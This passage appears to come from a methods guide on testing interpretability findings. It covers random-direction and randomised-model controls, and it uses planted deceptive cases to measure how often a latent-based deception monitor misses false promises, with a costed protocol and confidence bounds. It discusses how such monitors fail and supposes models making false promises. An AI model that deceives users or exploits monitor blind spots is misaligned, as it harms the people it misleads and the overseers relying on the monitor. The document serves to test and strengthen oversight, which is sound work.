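Random directions can control for more than the size of the change to a model's activations. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds. The first can point anywhere, while the second are random combinations of the eight directions along which activations vary most. To make the third kind, the researchers take the difference in activations between paired opposite examples, such as a deceptive and an honest reply, then flip the sign of each difference at random before averaging. This keeps the texts and the method but aims to remove the consistent link to the behaviour.

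One random direction is too few for a null control. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in language models, 15% to 31% of random directions had a consistent effect on the model's text, depending on the layer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen increased their set from 5 random directions to 50 for their main comparison.

Some findings survive these controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested 109 steering settings and found an average shift of 0.124 towards the intended behaviour. The average shift was close to zero for all three controls: random pushes of the same size, directions learned from shuffled labels, and random pushes that disrupted the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the tested steering did.

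Comparisons with untrained models show that guessing is often too easy a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 100 randomised copies. Sentiment probes on BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the difference from the randomised copies was not statistically significant at any layer. In a test on Pythia-160M, however, the later layers carried more information about the locations of places than layers with random weights.

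Comparison with a randomised model can also help an evaluator choose between scores. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a normal and a randomised Pythia-1B. The SAEs for the normal model did clearly better on most tests that use marked examples, such as sparse probing, but only slightly better on written labels, which is consistent with Heap and colleagues' result for label scores. This difference gives the evaluator a reason to put more weight on tests that use marked examples.

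Many of these controls take little compute. Shuffling marks requires no new activations, and randomly rotating the activations at one layer takes at most one run of the model. Frozen dictionaries take more, since Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't require such tests in exploratory work, where researchers are only looking for ideas to test later.

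### Planted positives

Null controls help little with a claim that no deception occurred, because a broken monitor also flags nothing. To test such a claim, the evaluator needs to mix known cases of deception, called planted positives, into the transcripts. The share of these that the monitor flags measures its recall directly.

Even a small number of planted cases can show that a monitor misses most of what it should detect. If it flags none of 20 planted cases, its recall is below 14% with 95% confidence. If it flags 72 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 62% to 81%.

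Comparing probes can also show where the monitor loses cases. Suppose a probe on raw activations catches 95 of 100 planted lies, a probe on all the latents catches 90, and the labelled latents catch 40, all at the same false positive rate. The dictionary has kept most of the information, so the loss is probably mostly due to the choice of latents.

The planted cases have to resemble the deception the monitor is meant to detect. Lies written by another model are a poor substitute because the monitored model reads them rather than producing them. Getting the monitored model to make false promises itself is better, for example by giving it a payment record and a reason to contradict that record, although the model may then be role-playing. Recall measured on planted cases therefore applies only to similar cases.

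### A protocol for "no deception latent fired"

Suppose an evaluator has run eight latents with labels about deception on 1,000 test conversations and seen no alarms. Before starting the checks, she writes down the latents, layer, threshold and transcripts behind the claim. She then works through the checks roughly in order of cost, which she can estimate as follows for a small open model:

| Check | Cost | Result that would weaken the claim | What she does then |
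|---|---|---|---|
| Use lower thresholds and other ways of averaging over tokens | Minutes, from saved scores | Alarms appear just below the threshold | Reads those transcripts and reports the threshold |
| Plant 20 known cases | A few hours | The monitor flags none | Withdraws the claim as evidence about deception |
| Plant 100 more, with new wording and other kinds of lie | About a day | Recall is low for some kinds | Limits the claim to the kinds it catches |
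| Label the latents again with another model and new texts, then repeat the search | Hours to days of model calls | The search finds other deception latents, and some of them fire | Drops the claim as worded and reads the transcripts |
| Run a probe on raw activations, at several layers | About a day, if she has marked examples | The probe flags conversations that the latents missed | Checks them against other records |
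| Train new dictionaries and repeat the analysis | About 12 GPU-hours each, plus labelling | Recall on planted cases falls sharply | Limits the claim to the original dictionary |

She can stop early if the 20 planted cases show that the monitor can't detect what it is meant to catch. She should pay for new dictionaries only if the claim has passed the cheaper checks and an important decision depends on it.

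Suppose none of the 24 versions of her analysis produces an alarm, and the original monitor flags 72 of 100 planted false promises. By the rule of three, the alarm rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing by 62%, the lower end of the interval for recall, gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the rate of false promises like the planted ones. In the least favourable version, the monitor flags 41 of the 100, so the lower end of the interval falls to about 31% and the limit rises to about 1%.

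She can't conclude that the model never deceived anyone, but she could write:

A monitor using eight latents with labels about deception flagged none of the 1,000 test conversations. It flagged 72 of 100 planted false promises about refunds, and this count ranged from 41 to 79 across 24 versions of the analysis. If unplanted false promises about refunds resemble the planted ones, they probably occurred in fewer than 1% of the test conversations. The monitor flagged only 3 of 50 planted lies on other subjects, so the lack of alarms is very weak evidence that the conversations contained no such lies.
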